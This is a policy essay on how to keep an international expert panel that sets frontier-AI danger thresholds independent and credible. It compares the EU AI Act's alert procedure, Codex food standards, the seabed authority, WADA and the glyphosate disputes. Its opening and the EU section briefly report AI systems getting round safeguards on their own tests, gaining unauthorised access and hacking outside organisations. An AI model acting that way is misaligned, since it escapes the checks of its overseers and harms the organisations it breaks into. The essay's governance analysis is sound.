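# How to keep an expert panel that sets AI danger thresholds independent and credible

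## What a threshold panel would do, and who sets AI danger thresholds now

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from twenty countries, together with the President of the European Commission, issued a joint appeal about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had launched the appeal. The signatories pointed to AI systems that had recently got round the safeguards on their own tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Five days earlier, Støre had told the news agency NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced, the government would have stepped in, as Digi.no reported in *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

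In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make three requests. They want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They want the member states of the United Nations to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". That institution should be able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

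Stubb went further than "explore" in the launch statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he urged member states to act so that such bodies would exist. But he did not say who would decide where the thresholds lie, or who would judge that a particular model has crossed one. States cannot meet about a crossed threshold until someone has done both jobs, and diplomats would have to hand both to specialists. A *threshold panel* is an international expert panel that would do these jobs, including deciding which AI capabilities count as dangerous.

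The idea predates the Call. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched four possible institutions, and a threshold panel borrows from two of them. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ho and colleagues expected politics and limited scientific knowledge to hamper the Commission. For the Organization, they worried that standards would lag behind the technology and that some states would see no reason to join. A threshold panel would assess the science as the Commission would, but its conclusions would work somewhat like the Organization's standards, so it is likely to face both sets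 of problems.

Several major powers have not joined the call for frontier AI control. Its first signatories included Germany, Canada, Spain, the Netherlands, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, without the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. France had joined by 24 September. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. The United States does not think AI needs global controls, while China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to the Irish Times article *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). A panel that only the signatories recognised would therefore set thresholds mostly for models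 built elsewhere.

### What counts as a threshold

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which a defined duty or restriction begins. For example, a threshold might be set where a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Testers would measure how much further someone with basic scientific training and no weapons experience gets with the model than with only textbooks and a search engine. If the novice gets a good deal further, the model has crossed the threshold. The developer (the company or laboratory that trained the model) might then have to guard the model's files against theft, block certain requests, or notify a regulator before release. The developer can still sell the model once the safeguards are in place. Defining "a good deal further" is a separate drafting problem.

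A *red line* is an outright prohibition on a capability or behaviour. Niki Iliadis, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Mark Nitzberg, who organised the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), describe red lines as bans on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". They asked governments to agree on some by the end of 2026. One of their examples is a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to an AI system. In the example of the novice and his weapon, a red line would prohibit companies from releasing any model with that ability, whatever safeguards they offered.

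People often confuse thresholds with red lines. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations and the European Union agreed to work on criteria, including capabilities, safeguards and foreseeable misuses, for judging when a frontier model's risks become severe. Such criteria describe a threshold, because safeguards count in the model's favour. Computer Weekly presented the agreement as a prohibition in its headline, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. The confusion matters for panel design, since a company will fight a ban much harder than a duty to add safeguards. Red lines also require measurement. Iliadis, Segerie and Nitzberg give another example, a ban on deploying systems whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" to manipulate large populations. Someone would have to show that a system exceeded that level before the ban could apply.

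Regulators also use a *training-compute threshold*, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can calculate this number before training the model, and an inspector can check it against computing records without running experiments on novices. But the number is only a proxy for the ability that worries people, and it becomes less reliable over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that decline comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't change the number of operations, and part comes from better algorithms, which reduce it. So a model that can help a novice may fall below a threshold that a model with the same ability would have exceeded a few years earlier.

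### Who draws the lines now

Developers set most AI danger thresholds now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that names the abilities the company considers dangerous and the precautions it will take when a model acquires them. At the Seoul summit, a group of companies promised to set such thresholds for themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold close to the example above, which a model reaches if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. That July, OpenAI applied the matching safeguards to ChatGPT agent, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

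OpenAI deserves credit for making the cautious decision. But the company also wrote the threshold, arranged the tests, read the results and chose the safeguards, and it can rewrite the framework when it likes. If it had decided the other way, no outside body would have had the authority to overrule it. The arrangement does have advantages, because the developer knows the model better than anyone else and can change a bad threshold in weeks. An international panel will struggle to match that speed, and a panel that is slower and less well informed than the companies could leave everyone worse off.

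Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on its capabilities, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026, can alert it to such models. The Act also contains red lines in the strict sense, such as a ban on certain kinds of social scoring.

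National governments act by order or by agreement. SecurityWeek reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration issued a directive that prevented foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed American officials' recognition of the danger of such models but criticised the response as "strictly nationalist".

The agreements are weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a "morally binding" commitment. Görgen (2026), a critic of the accord, writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's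 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

In the Paris declaration of 9 November, six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with independent third-party evaluation under national authorities (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, said the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

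### Independence, credibility and legitimacy

None of these thresholds comes from a body that is independent of both the companies and the governments with a stake in the result. *Independence* here means freedom from control by anyone who gains or loses from a finding, whether a company, a government, a funder or the organisation that hosts the panel. A panel can be independent and still not be believed or obeyed, because that depends on other people.

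In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, David Cash and colleagues (2003) found that scientific advice about the environment and development tends to influence decisions when the people involved see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Advice is salient if it is relevant to a decision that someone actually has to make, so a finding about a model's biology skills has little salience if it arrives a year after the model's release. Advice is credible if informed people believe the findings are technically sound. Cash and colleagues call it legitimate if people believe the process was unbiased and treated opposing views and interests fairly.

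When a finding carries legal force, legitimacy requires more than a fair process. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, treat legitimacy as the right to rule, and they distinguish having that right from being widely believed to have it. They argue that the consent of states is not enough to confer the right, and that an institution must avoid serious injustice, do better than the feasible alternatives, keep to its own stated procedures and goals, and give outsiders the information they need to challenge it. A panel's designer should care about the right itself, but whether a finding has any effect depends on whether people believe the panel has that right. For a threshold panel, *legitimacy* therefore means that those bound by a finding accept the panel's right to make it.

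A testing body can be credible without being legitimate. If a US-led body with the best evaluators in the world and full access to a new model found that the model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, specialists in Beijing or Pretoria might check its methods and agree with the whole report. Their governments could still refuse to act on it, because a foreign power runs the body and they had no part in choosing it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have each published a plan for AI regulation that includes a US-led body, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

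Suppose instead that the UN General Assembly elects a panel of diplomats in an open vote, with seats for every region. The panel has legitimacy, because governments accept that it may rule on the model. But it lacks credibility, because its members cannot tell a good experiment on novices from a bad one, and biologists ignore what they publish.

It is hard to combine the best evaluators with the fairest election. Cash and colleagues found that efforts to raise one of the three qualities usually lower the others. Widening the panel's membership can dilute its expertise, while limiting it to the people who know frontier models best means relying heavily on people whom developers have paid. For example, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* had eleven authors, of whom three worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another had a contract with OpenAI.

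### Why a binding finding invites control

A finding has a *binding consequence* when a legal duty, ban, price or penalty follows from it. Suppose the panel's finding about the novice obliges the developer to hold the model back until it has built better safeguards. The developer loses months of sales. Its rivals gain those sales, so they have an interest in a finding against it. The developer's home government sees its national lead shrink, while a competing government would welcome the delay. States with no frontier developers may fear that a strict threshold will cut them off from useful models, a worry the Call's signatories acknowledged when they warned against widening the gap in access. The central difficulty is that the binding consequences that make a panel's findings worth having also give all these parties a reason to want control over who sits on the panel, who pays for it and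 what evidence it sees.

People asked to design a body that will oversee them tend to design one they can accept, even when they act in good faith. Altman told the G7 summit in June that AI safety should not be left to tech companies and that countries need an "international forum" to draw up the rules. He may well have meant it, but the plan he published still favours a body led by his own country's government.

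One option is to make the panel purely advisory, like the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Companies and governments have less to gain by capturing a panel whose reports impose no obligations. But developers and a few governments would keep the power to set thresholds, and the Call's signatories were asking for something that could at least bring states into negotiations.

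A designer has to settle the panel's legal force first, because it determines how much pressure the rest of the design must withstand. The wording of the thresholds comes next, since a vague threshold lets the parties reopen the argument every time a model comes close to it. The designer then has to decide how to choose members and what to do about their ties to industry. Members need evidence, most of which developers hold, and a voting rule for cases the evidence does not settle. Those who lose a vote need a protected way to explain why they disagreed. The panel also needs a way to withstand a government that dislikes a finding, and to admit it when the government turns out to be right.

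## Deciding what legal force the panel's findings have

The charter has to say what happens if the panel's members agree, for example, that a new model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. The possibilities range from nothing to a finding that takes effect at once and cannot be appealed, and existing expert bodies cover most of that range. Each of the five arrangements below, ordered from weakest to strongest, starts with a clause that could go in a charter.

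### Advice only

> The panel shall publish its findings. No state or developer acquires a duty because of them.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the *UN AI panel*) "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to the United Nations' *FAQ* about it. Its members write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and can issue shorter briefs on subjects they think need one. They present the report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN member states that has no regulatory powers either.

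Under this clause, the panel would publish its finding about the novice as a brief, and the developer could keep selling the model. In return, the panel gets a good deal of freedom, and no UN official reviews or approves its findings.

But the panel's advice could still gain legal force that the panel wasn't designed to have. Any parliament could write "the capabilities that the UN panel considers dangerous" into a national law. Something similar happened to international food standards in 1995.

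### A trigger that an authority must answer

> When the panel issues an alert, the authority shall decide within two weeks whether to act, and shall publish its reasons.

The European Union has most of this clause, though not the part about reasons. Its scientific panel of 60 experts (the *EU AI panel*) can send a *qualified alert* to the AI Office, the department of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 90 of the Act and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set out the procedure:

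1. Panel members draft an alert, which they can do on their own initiative. They need reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert has to give the facts, the reasons and a point of contact at the developer.
2. The panel votes. A simple majority of all members must agree, so a full panel needs 31 votes.
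3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. The two weeks start when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information, in which case the alert doesn't count as complete until the information arrives.
4. If the Office decides to act, it first informs the board of member-state representatives. The panel's secretariat then appoints three panel members to advise on the measures.
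5. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

The Commission can act in several ways. Under Article 91, it can demand documents from the developer. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and the Commission can appoint panel members to do the testing. The strongest powers are in Article 93, which lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw the model from the market. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding. Under Article 52, the Commission can also respond to an alert by designating the model as one with systemic risk, which brings the extra duties described earlier. The developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it needs new reasons.

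All of these powers are optional. Recital 163, in the Act's introductory text, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but under the operative wording of Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information from a developer, but not when it closes an alert, which matters much more.

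The European Commission had announced no qualified alert by 25 November 2026, though there could be one the public hasn't heard about, since the regulation has no rule on announcing them. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts for the year before its full investigative powers began in August 2026. But it didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year.

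By autumn 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations, and the panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. This seemed a good occasion for a first alert, but the AI Office was already using its own powers to request information from the two companies. Panel members contributed questions to those requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They could do this useful work without an alert. An open letter that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* urges EU leaders to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to market removal and fines.

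It is unclear how much further the Office can go. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act even covers a model that escapes from its developer's test environment. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the staff of the Office's evaluation unit at 36. The effect of a panel's alert depends on the authority that acts on it, and an international panel would first have to find one, because there is no global AI Office. The most likely substitute is a group of national regulators that each promise to respond to the same alert.

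### Reference by another treaty

> A state whose restrictions on AI models go beyond the panel's thresholds shall justify them scientifically if another state objects.

This clause adapts a rule from food regulation. The Codex Alimentarius Commission ("Codex") is the UN body for food standards, which the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization created in 1963. A separate committee of independent scientists advises it on how much of a drug's residue people can safely eat, and its member governments then vote on whether to adopt a limit. The scientists do *risk assessment*, estimating how likely and how bad a harm is, and the governments do *risk management*, deciding how much of that harm to accept.

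For three decades, Codex limits bound no one. Thomas (2006), in *The Impacts and Implications of Post-1995 Linkages*, describes a "gentlemen's club" whose standards governments could accept, reject, or accept with deviations, often unspecified. In 1995 the new World Trade Organization (WTO) took over the SPS agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. The agreement requires WTO members to base their food rules on international standards and names Codex as the source of those standards. A country may be stricter than Codex if it has a scientific justification. It may also take provisional measures when there is too little evidence, provided it keeps looking for more.

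Codex limits still didn't become law anywhere. In October 1995 a British minister correctly told Parliament that they "are not binding on codex member countries" (Hansard, 1995). But the WTO's representative explained at a later session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission that a government with stricter rules could have to justify them if another country challenged them. Giving a Codex text a softer title would probably make no difference. A government that lost such a case and kept its rule could face trade sanctions. So an exporter now had a strong reason to want a Codex limit, and a country that banned the product had an equally strong reason to block one.

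In the late 1980s, the European Community banned growth hormones in livestock and imports of meat from treated animals. The United States used the hormones widely. In July 1991, Codex voted not to set limits for four of them, although its own scientists had found them safe under specified conditions. Europe argued partly that consumers were worried and that nobody needed the hormones, according to Carol Kramer's *Implications of the Hormone Controversy for International Food Safety Standards* (Resources, 1991).

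Codex took up the hormone limits again in July 1995, six months after the WTO opened. According to the report of its twenty-first session (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 1995), Spain asked on behalf of the EU to postpone the decision until after a scientific conference later that year. The motion failed by 28 votes to 31, with 5 abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and Codex adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, so fewer than half of the delegations taking part had voted yes. The European Community's observer said the secret ballot cast doubt on the value of Codex standards and hinted that the Community might rethink its participation. Several EU member states promptly dissociated themselves from that suggestion.

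The limits soon mattered in a trade dispute. The United States challenged the European ban at the WTO, and in 1997 the WTO's panel of judges ruled that Europe must either adopt the international standard or show scientifically that the hormones posed an identifiable risk, according to Earthjustice's *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization*. The WTO's Appellate Body softened this in early 1998, holding that countries don't have to conform to Codex standards and that the complaining country has to make its case first. Europe still lost because its ban did not rest on a proper risk assessment. It kept the ban, and in 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year.

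Codex had a similar dispute over ractopamine, a feed drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Scientists had evaluated it several times, and the proposed limits had been awaiting final adoption since 2010. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* pointed out that a limit would make it easier for the United States to challenge countries that banned the drug. At the July 2012 session the EU asked for a secret ballot, although the Community's observer had deplored one seventeen years earlier. Delegates voted 92 to 41 for secrecy, 68 to 64 to hold a vote at all, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). FAO (2012) reports seven abstentions. If one delegate had changed sides, the result would have been a tie. The American delegation was pleased with the outcome but said that voting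 should be a rare exception to consensus, meaning adoption without formal objection.

### Whether legal force damaged Codex

*The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Burkard, 2012) argues that looming trade disputes pushed the Commission from consensus towards majority voting, which may undermine both its legitimacy and the universality of its standards. Some delegates did change how they behaved. The Commission reported that at the 1995 session France withheld its agreement on standards for cereals and pulses because the WTO might use even their optional provisions as a reference.

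The fate of two other drugs supports him too. At that 1995 session, the EU won a vote of 33 to 31 to postpone limits on a growth hormone for dairy cows. DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) reported that the limits had still not been adopted in July 2015, after a third scientific assessment. In 2012, the EU and others argued that the expert committee shouldn't evaluate the livestock drug zilpaterol, since the EU would block consensus whatever the scientists found. The FAO's legal counsel advised otherwise and the evaluation went ahead, but this is an ugly precedent, because parties have a motive to stop experts from making a finding once it has consequences.

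Codex overruled its scientists on hormones in 1991, before the WTO existed, but this is weak evidence that the dispute would have arisen without the prospect of legal force. Kramer notes that a draft of the trade agreement had by then named Codex as a reference body, so the governments voting may well have expected its standards to gain legal force.

The fights affected little of Codex's work, which is better evidence for the defence. The 2012 session that split over ractopamine also adopted more than 270 pesticide limits and over 150 food-additive provisions. Thomas agrees that the link politicised Codex and produced deadlock, but argues that the link's effects could still strengthen Codex's influence and raise food standards in the long run.

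Legal force probably raised the stakes of an existing dispute considerably. The damage came from attaching that force to a procedure that nobody had designed for it. A simple majority of those present was adequate for recommendations that any government could ignore. The WTO agreement made the same vote grounds for sanctions without changing the voting rule, and Thomas finds the link "more incidental than deliberate". The same could happen to an AI panel if a trade agreement adopted its thresholds ten years after its founding, so its charter should say which outside uses of its findings it permits, or at least require a review of its procedures when a new use appears.

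Copying the WTO rule for AI would also put legal pressure on the wrong countries. Under the SPS agreement, a country can be challenged for food rules stricter than the international standard, but not for rules that are too lax. If an AI trade agreement worked the same way and Finland blocked a model that the panel had not found dangerous, Finland would have to defend its decision. A country that let its companies release a model that teaches novices to make weapons would face no challenge under the agreement. The thresholds would limit how cautious countries could be, whereas the states asking for an international body want a minimum level of caution.

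### Adoption unless overturned

> A finding takes effect after sixty days unless two thirds of the member states vote to reject it.

The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor outside any country's jurisdiction. Companies and states submit a plan of work, which a body of experts called the Legal and Technical Commission reviews. The Authority's Council of 36 states then decides. But under the 1994 agreement on implementing the seabed part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Council can reject a plan the experts recommend only if two thirds of the members voting agree, including a majority within each of several groups of states. One group consists of four states elected from among the eight with the largest investments in seabed mining, so if all four vote, two of them can block the rejection. If the Council does nothing, a recommended plan normally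 counts as approved after 60 days.

A default like this requires governments that dislike a finding to assemble a large majority against it, in the open and within a deadline. If the seabed council does nothing, it adopts the experts' view, whereas under the EU's alert procedure a busy or nervous office can let the matter drop.

The seabed default protects the Legal and Technical Commission's recommendations only when they favor a plan, though. If the Commission recommends against a plan, the Council can approve it anyway under its ordinary voting rules. That suits a body whose founders wanted mining to start, but the same text applied to AI would make a panel's clearances nearly impossible to overturn while letting any reasonably large coalition set aside its warnings. For AI, the strong default should instead protect findings that a model has crossed a threshold. Clearances don't need one,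 because wrongly clearing a model would be harder to undo than wrongly flagging it.

### Findings that are final

> The panel's list of dangerous capabilities is final. No developer may challenge a listing before any court or tribunal.

A panel's findings can have a mild form of finality, in which a government makes the decision and it becomes final if it is based on the panel's recommendations. The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf works this way. Coastal states have rights to seabed resources up to 200 nautical miles out, and sometimes further if the continental shelf extends beyond that. A state that wants the extra area submits geological data to the Commission's 21 scientists, who make recommendations. Under Article 76 of the Law of the Sea convention, the limits that the state then sets "on the basis of these recommendations" are final and binding.

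The scientists' report takes effect only if the state acts on it, and any limits the state sets based on the report are final. A state that disagrees can send in a revised submission. Russia made its first submission in 2001, the scientists asked for more work in 2002, and they did not complete their recommendations on Russia's main Arctic claim until 2023. The convention also bars the scientists from settling borders between neighbours. The United States never joined the convention, and in December 2023 it announced its limits on its own.

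An AI panel could offer developers a similar bargain. A company that submitted its model's test results and followed the panel's recommendations on safeguards would receive a status that other governments had agreed not to reopen. This would be valuable to a company facing thirty national regulators, but it would not constrain companies or countries that chose to stay outside the arrangement.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) makes binding decisions about which substances and methods athletes may not use. It publishes them every year in a Prohibited List, normally with three months' notice. A substance can go on the List if it meets two of three criteria: it can enhance performance, it is a risk to health, or its use violates the "spirit of sport". Under Article 4.3.3 of the World Anti-Doping Code, WADA's decision to list a substance is final. An athlete can contest the laboratory's work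 or argue that she wasn't at fault, but she cannot argue that the substance doesn't belong on the List.

In 2021 the American sprinter Sha'Carri Richardson won the 100 metres at the US Olympic trials, tested positive for cannabis, and lost her place in the Olympic event. Many people doubted that cannabis makes anyone run faster, but no tribunal could have considered that question. WADA later reviewed cannabis's place on its list of banned substances and kept it there.

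WADA's rule is harsh to individual athletes, but it is sensible. Without it, every doping hearing would turn into a trial about pharmacology, which would favor whoever could afford the best expert witnesses. An AI panel would face the same problem, since developers can afford very good ones. Under WADA's rule, a developer could argue that its model had not crossed the threshold and that the testers had botched the experiment on novices, but it could not argue, model by model, that the danger of help with biological weapons is overrated.

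WADA can make its list of banned substances final because athletes who reject its Code can't compete. A panel setting AI thresholds would need a similar penalty for rejecting its findings, such as loss of access to large markets or advanced chips. Finality also leaves mistakes in place until the next revision, and AI thresholds are likely to contain more mistakes than a list of steroids, at least for the first few years.

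### The democratic objection

The stronger arrangements all face a complaint that Earthjustice, an American environmental law group, made about hormones in beef. Ministers answerable to European voters had banned hormone-treated beef, and judges in a trade dispute then measured the ban against a standard that had passed by 33 votes to 29. Earthjustice said food companies had extensive influence in the body that adopted the standard, while consumers had very little. The complaint applies even if the scientists were right about the chemistry, because how much risk to accept, and for what benefit, is a choice about values. Experts have no special authority to make that choice, and voters can't dismiss them if they make it badly.

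This objection is much stronger against setting a threshold than against applying one. Applying a threshold means measuring, for example, whether a novice gets further with the model than with a textbook, and a public vote would not make that measurement more accurate. Setting one means deciding how much further is too far, which depends on the risks people will accept in return for the model's benefits. A country with few doctors might accept a slightly higher risk of weapons misuse to get a model that is very good at medicine. Another country might refuse, and biologists could not show that either choice is mistaken.

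The usual solution is to let a political body overrule the experts if it publishes its reasons. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, a government that sets a carbon budget at a different level from the one its advisory committee recommended must publish a statement explaining why. This forces the government to say whether it thinks the experts' measurement is wrong, which other scientists can check, or accepts the measurement but values the benefits more, which voters can judge. In the Codex ballots on ractopamine, governments didn't have to explain their votes, and because the ballots were secret, citizens couldn't even find out how their own delegates had voted.

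The reply works less well for an international panel than for a national one, because a majority of states is not an electorate. When a government is outvoted, its citizens have been overruled by foreigners, whether those foreigners are experts or diplomats. The hormone case suggests a rough remedy, which is to let a state keep its own rule if it accepts the economic cost. Europe lost that case but chose to keep its ban and lose trade.

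For AI, the consequences of departing from the panel's findings should depend on whether a country is stricter or laxer than the panel. A stricter country mostly harms itself, by going without useful models, so it should be free to do so and perhaps owe an explanation only to its own citizens. A laxer country endangers others, because a pathogen made with a model's help can spread across borders. Other states can fairly demand an explanation from it, and impose some penalty if the explanation is poor. The democratic objection also applies to the present arrangement, since voters can't remove the developers who now set most thresholds.

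The charter also needs a rule for what happens while governments decide whether to overrule a finding. If a developer releases a model for download on the first day, upholding the finding on the sixtieth would be too late, because copies would already have spread widely. The finding should therefore take effect at once and lapse if governments overturn it. If the finding turns out to be wrong, the developer may lose two months of sales, and the charter could provide for compensation.

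## Writing thresholds that can be measured and revised

If the panel's findings can stop sales immediately, everyone needs to interpret its thresholds the same way. Such thresholds are hard to write because they combine a measurement, such as how much a model helps a novice in an experiment, with a judgement about how much help is too much. If the panel publishes a single number, outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the experiment, and people who dislike the judgement then distrust the experiment too.

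Food regulators try to solve this by giving the measurement and the judgement to different people. Codex, for example, separates risk assessment from risk management. For pesticides, according to WHO's *Food safety* (2016), scientists at the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (the *pesticide meeting*) do the risk assessment, working out how much of a chemical people can safely eat every day.

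Even a threshold set by scientists can include a judgment about how cautious to be. For glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, the pesticide meeting's acceptable daily intake is up to 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight. The scientists took a dose that did rats no harm, 100 milligrams per kilogram, and divided it by 100. The rat dose is a finding, but dividing by 100 is a convention, with a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than rats and another ten in case some people are more sensitive than others. A more cautious society could divide by 1,000 without making a scientific mistake. Toxicologists state the factor openly, so anyone who disagrees with it can challenge it directly.

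### Glyphosate

In March 2015 the WHO's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), brought together 17 scientists from 11 countries, who classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 the pesticide meeting, which the WHO also helps to run, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people through their diet. It looked as if the WHO had contradicted itself.

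The two groups answered different questions. A *hazard* can cause harm under some conditions, while *risk* is how likely that harm is under actual conditions. A shark is a hazard, but it poses very little risk to people who stay on the beach. IARC (2015) explained that its classification of glyphosate, which is in the same category as red meat, indicates how strong the evidence is that it can cause cancer, and that a person's chance of cancer depends on factors such as their exposure. The pesticide meeting considered only the traces that people eat. WHO called the two pieces of work "different, yet complementary".

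The agencies also disagreed about the hazard itself. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2015 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic *hazard*, the opposite of IARC's answer to the same question. A committee of the European Chemicals Agency, also assessing hazard, decided in 2022 that glyphosate did not warrant a cancer classification. It kept that view in September 2026 after reviewing a study in which rats developed tumours at doses the EU considers safe, according to Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*. The groups disagreed partly because they used different evidence. IARC counts only publicly available studies, whereas many regulators rely mainly on companies' unpublished toxicology. The pesticide meeting used both, and gave the most weight to experiments in which living mammals swallowed the chemical.

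Few members of the public could tell where the two sides disagreed about the evidence and where they were answering different questions, and critics on each side turned to the other side's experts.

The pesticide meeting came under attack almost at once. Neslen (2016), in *UN/WHO Panel In Conflict Of Interest Row Over Glyphosate Cancer Risk*, reported that Alan Boobis, who co-chaired the meeting, also co-chaired a steering group at the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a non-profit that takes industry money. Angelo Moretto, the meeting's rapporteur, sat on the same steering group. In 2012 ILSI had accepted $500,000 from Monsanto, which developed Roundup, and $528,500 from a trade association that represents pesticide makers. WHO found no conflict of interest. It said that the experts' ILSI roles were unpaid and that it excludes anyone who has worked for industry on the chemicals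 under review. But it keeps experts' declarations of interest confidential, so outsiders could not check its finding.

In June 2017, Reuters reported that Aaron Blair, who had chaired the IARC group, had known about unpublished data from a large study of American farmers that showed no link between glyphosate and cancer. IARC (2017) replied that its groups review only published studies. It also said that a statistician who had criticised its finding in a journal had been paid for consulting with a lawyer for Monsanto. Gillam (2017), who works for a campaign group, later wrote that court documents showed Monsanto had given the Reuters reporter documents and talking points.

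Critics also attacked Christopher Portier, a scientist who had advised the IARC group, for his paid contract with a law firm involved in the glyphosate litigation. Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), a campaign group that defended him, reported his rate as $450 an hour. It conceded that he had not told EU officials about the contract before December 2015 or mentioned it to American officials in May 2016, though he had declared it in a scientific journal in March 2016.

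These accusations vary widely in strength. The most serious concerns the published literature, and it took the longest to have any effect. In December 2025, a toxicology journal retracted a 2000 review that Monsanto employees had ghostwritten, eight years after emails released in court revealed the ghostwriting, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). The ILSI ties were real, but they weren't needed to explain a finding that several regulators shared. Blair followed IARC's rule on unpublished data, so critics who disliked the rule should have challenged the rule itself.

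IARC's finding had consequences that IARC did not choose. California law treats an IARC classification as grounds for listing a chemical as a cause of cancer, and the state listed glyphosate in 2017. Thousands of cancer patients sued Monsanto and its later owner, Bayer. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for Bayer, though Maurin (2026) points out in *Pestizid unter Krebsverdacht* that the case concerned jurisdiction and not the cancer risk. The scientific dispute continued in November 2026, when researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses that link glyphosate to cancer. Health Nerd (2026) replied in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* that the analyses contain no new data.

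An AI panel could easily repeat this. Nearly every test of a dangerous capability is a hazard test. An experiment on novices can show that a model is able to help build a weapon, but not how many people want to build one, whether they could get the materials, or how often the developer's safeguards would stop them. If the UN AI panel reported that a model could teach novices to make weapons, and the EU AI panel reported that the same model posed little risk as sold, both could be right, but the press would report that the experts disagree.

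It would help if every finding opened with the same sentence, such as "This finding concerns what the model can do with its safeguards removed, and does not estimate how likely an attack is." Anyone quoting the finding as a prediction would then have to ignore its first line. This would not have prevented the dispute over evidence, but it would have revealed it much earlier.

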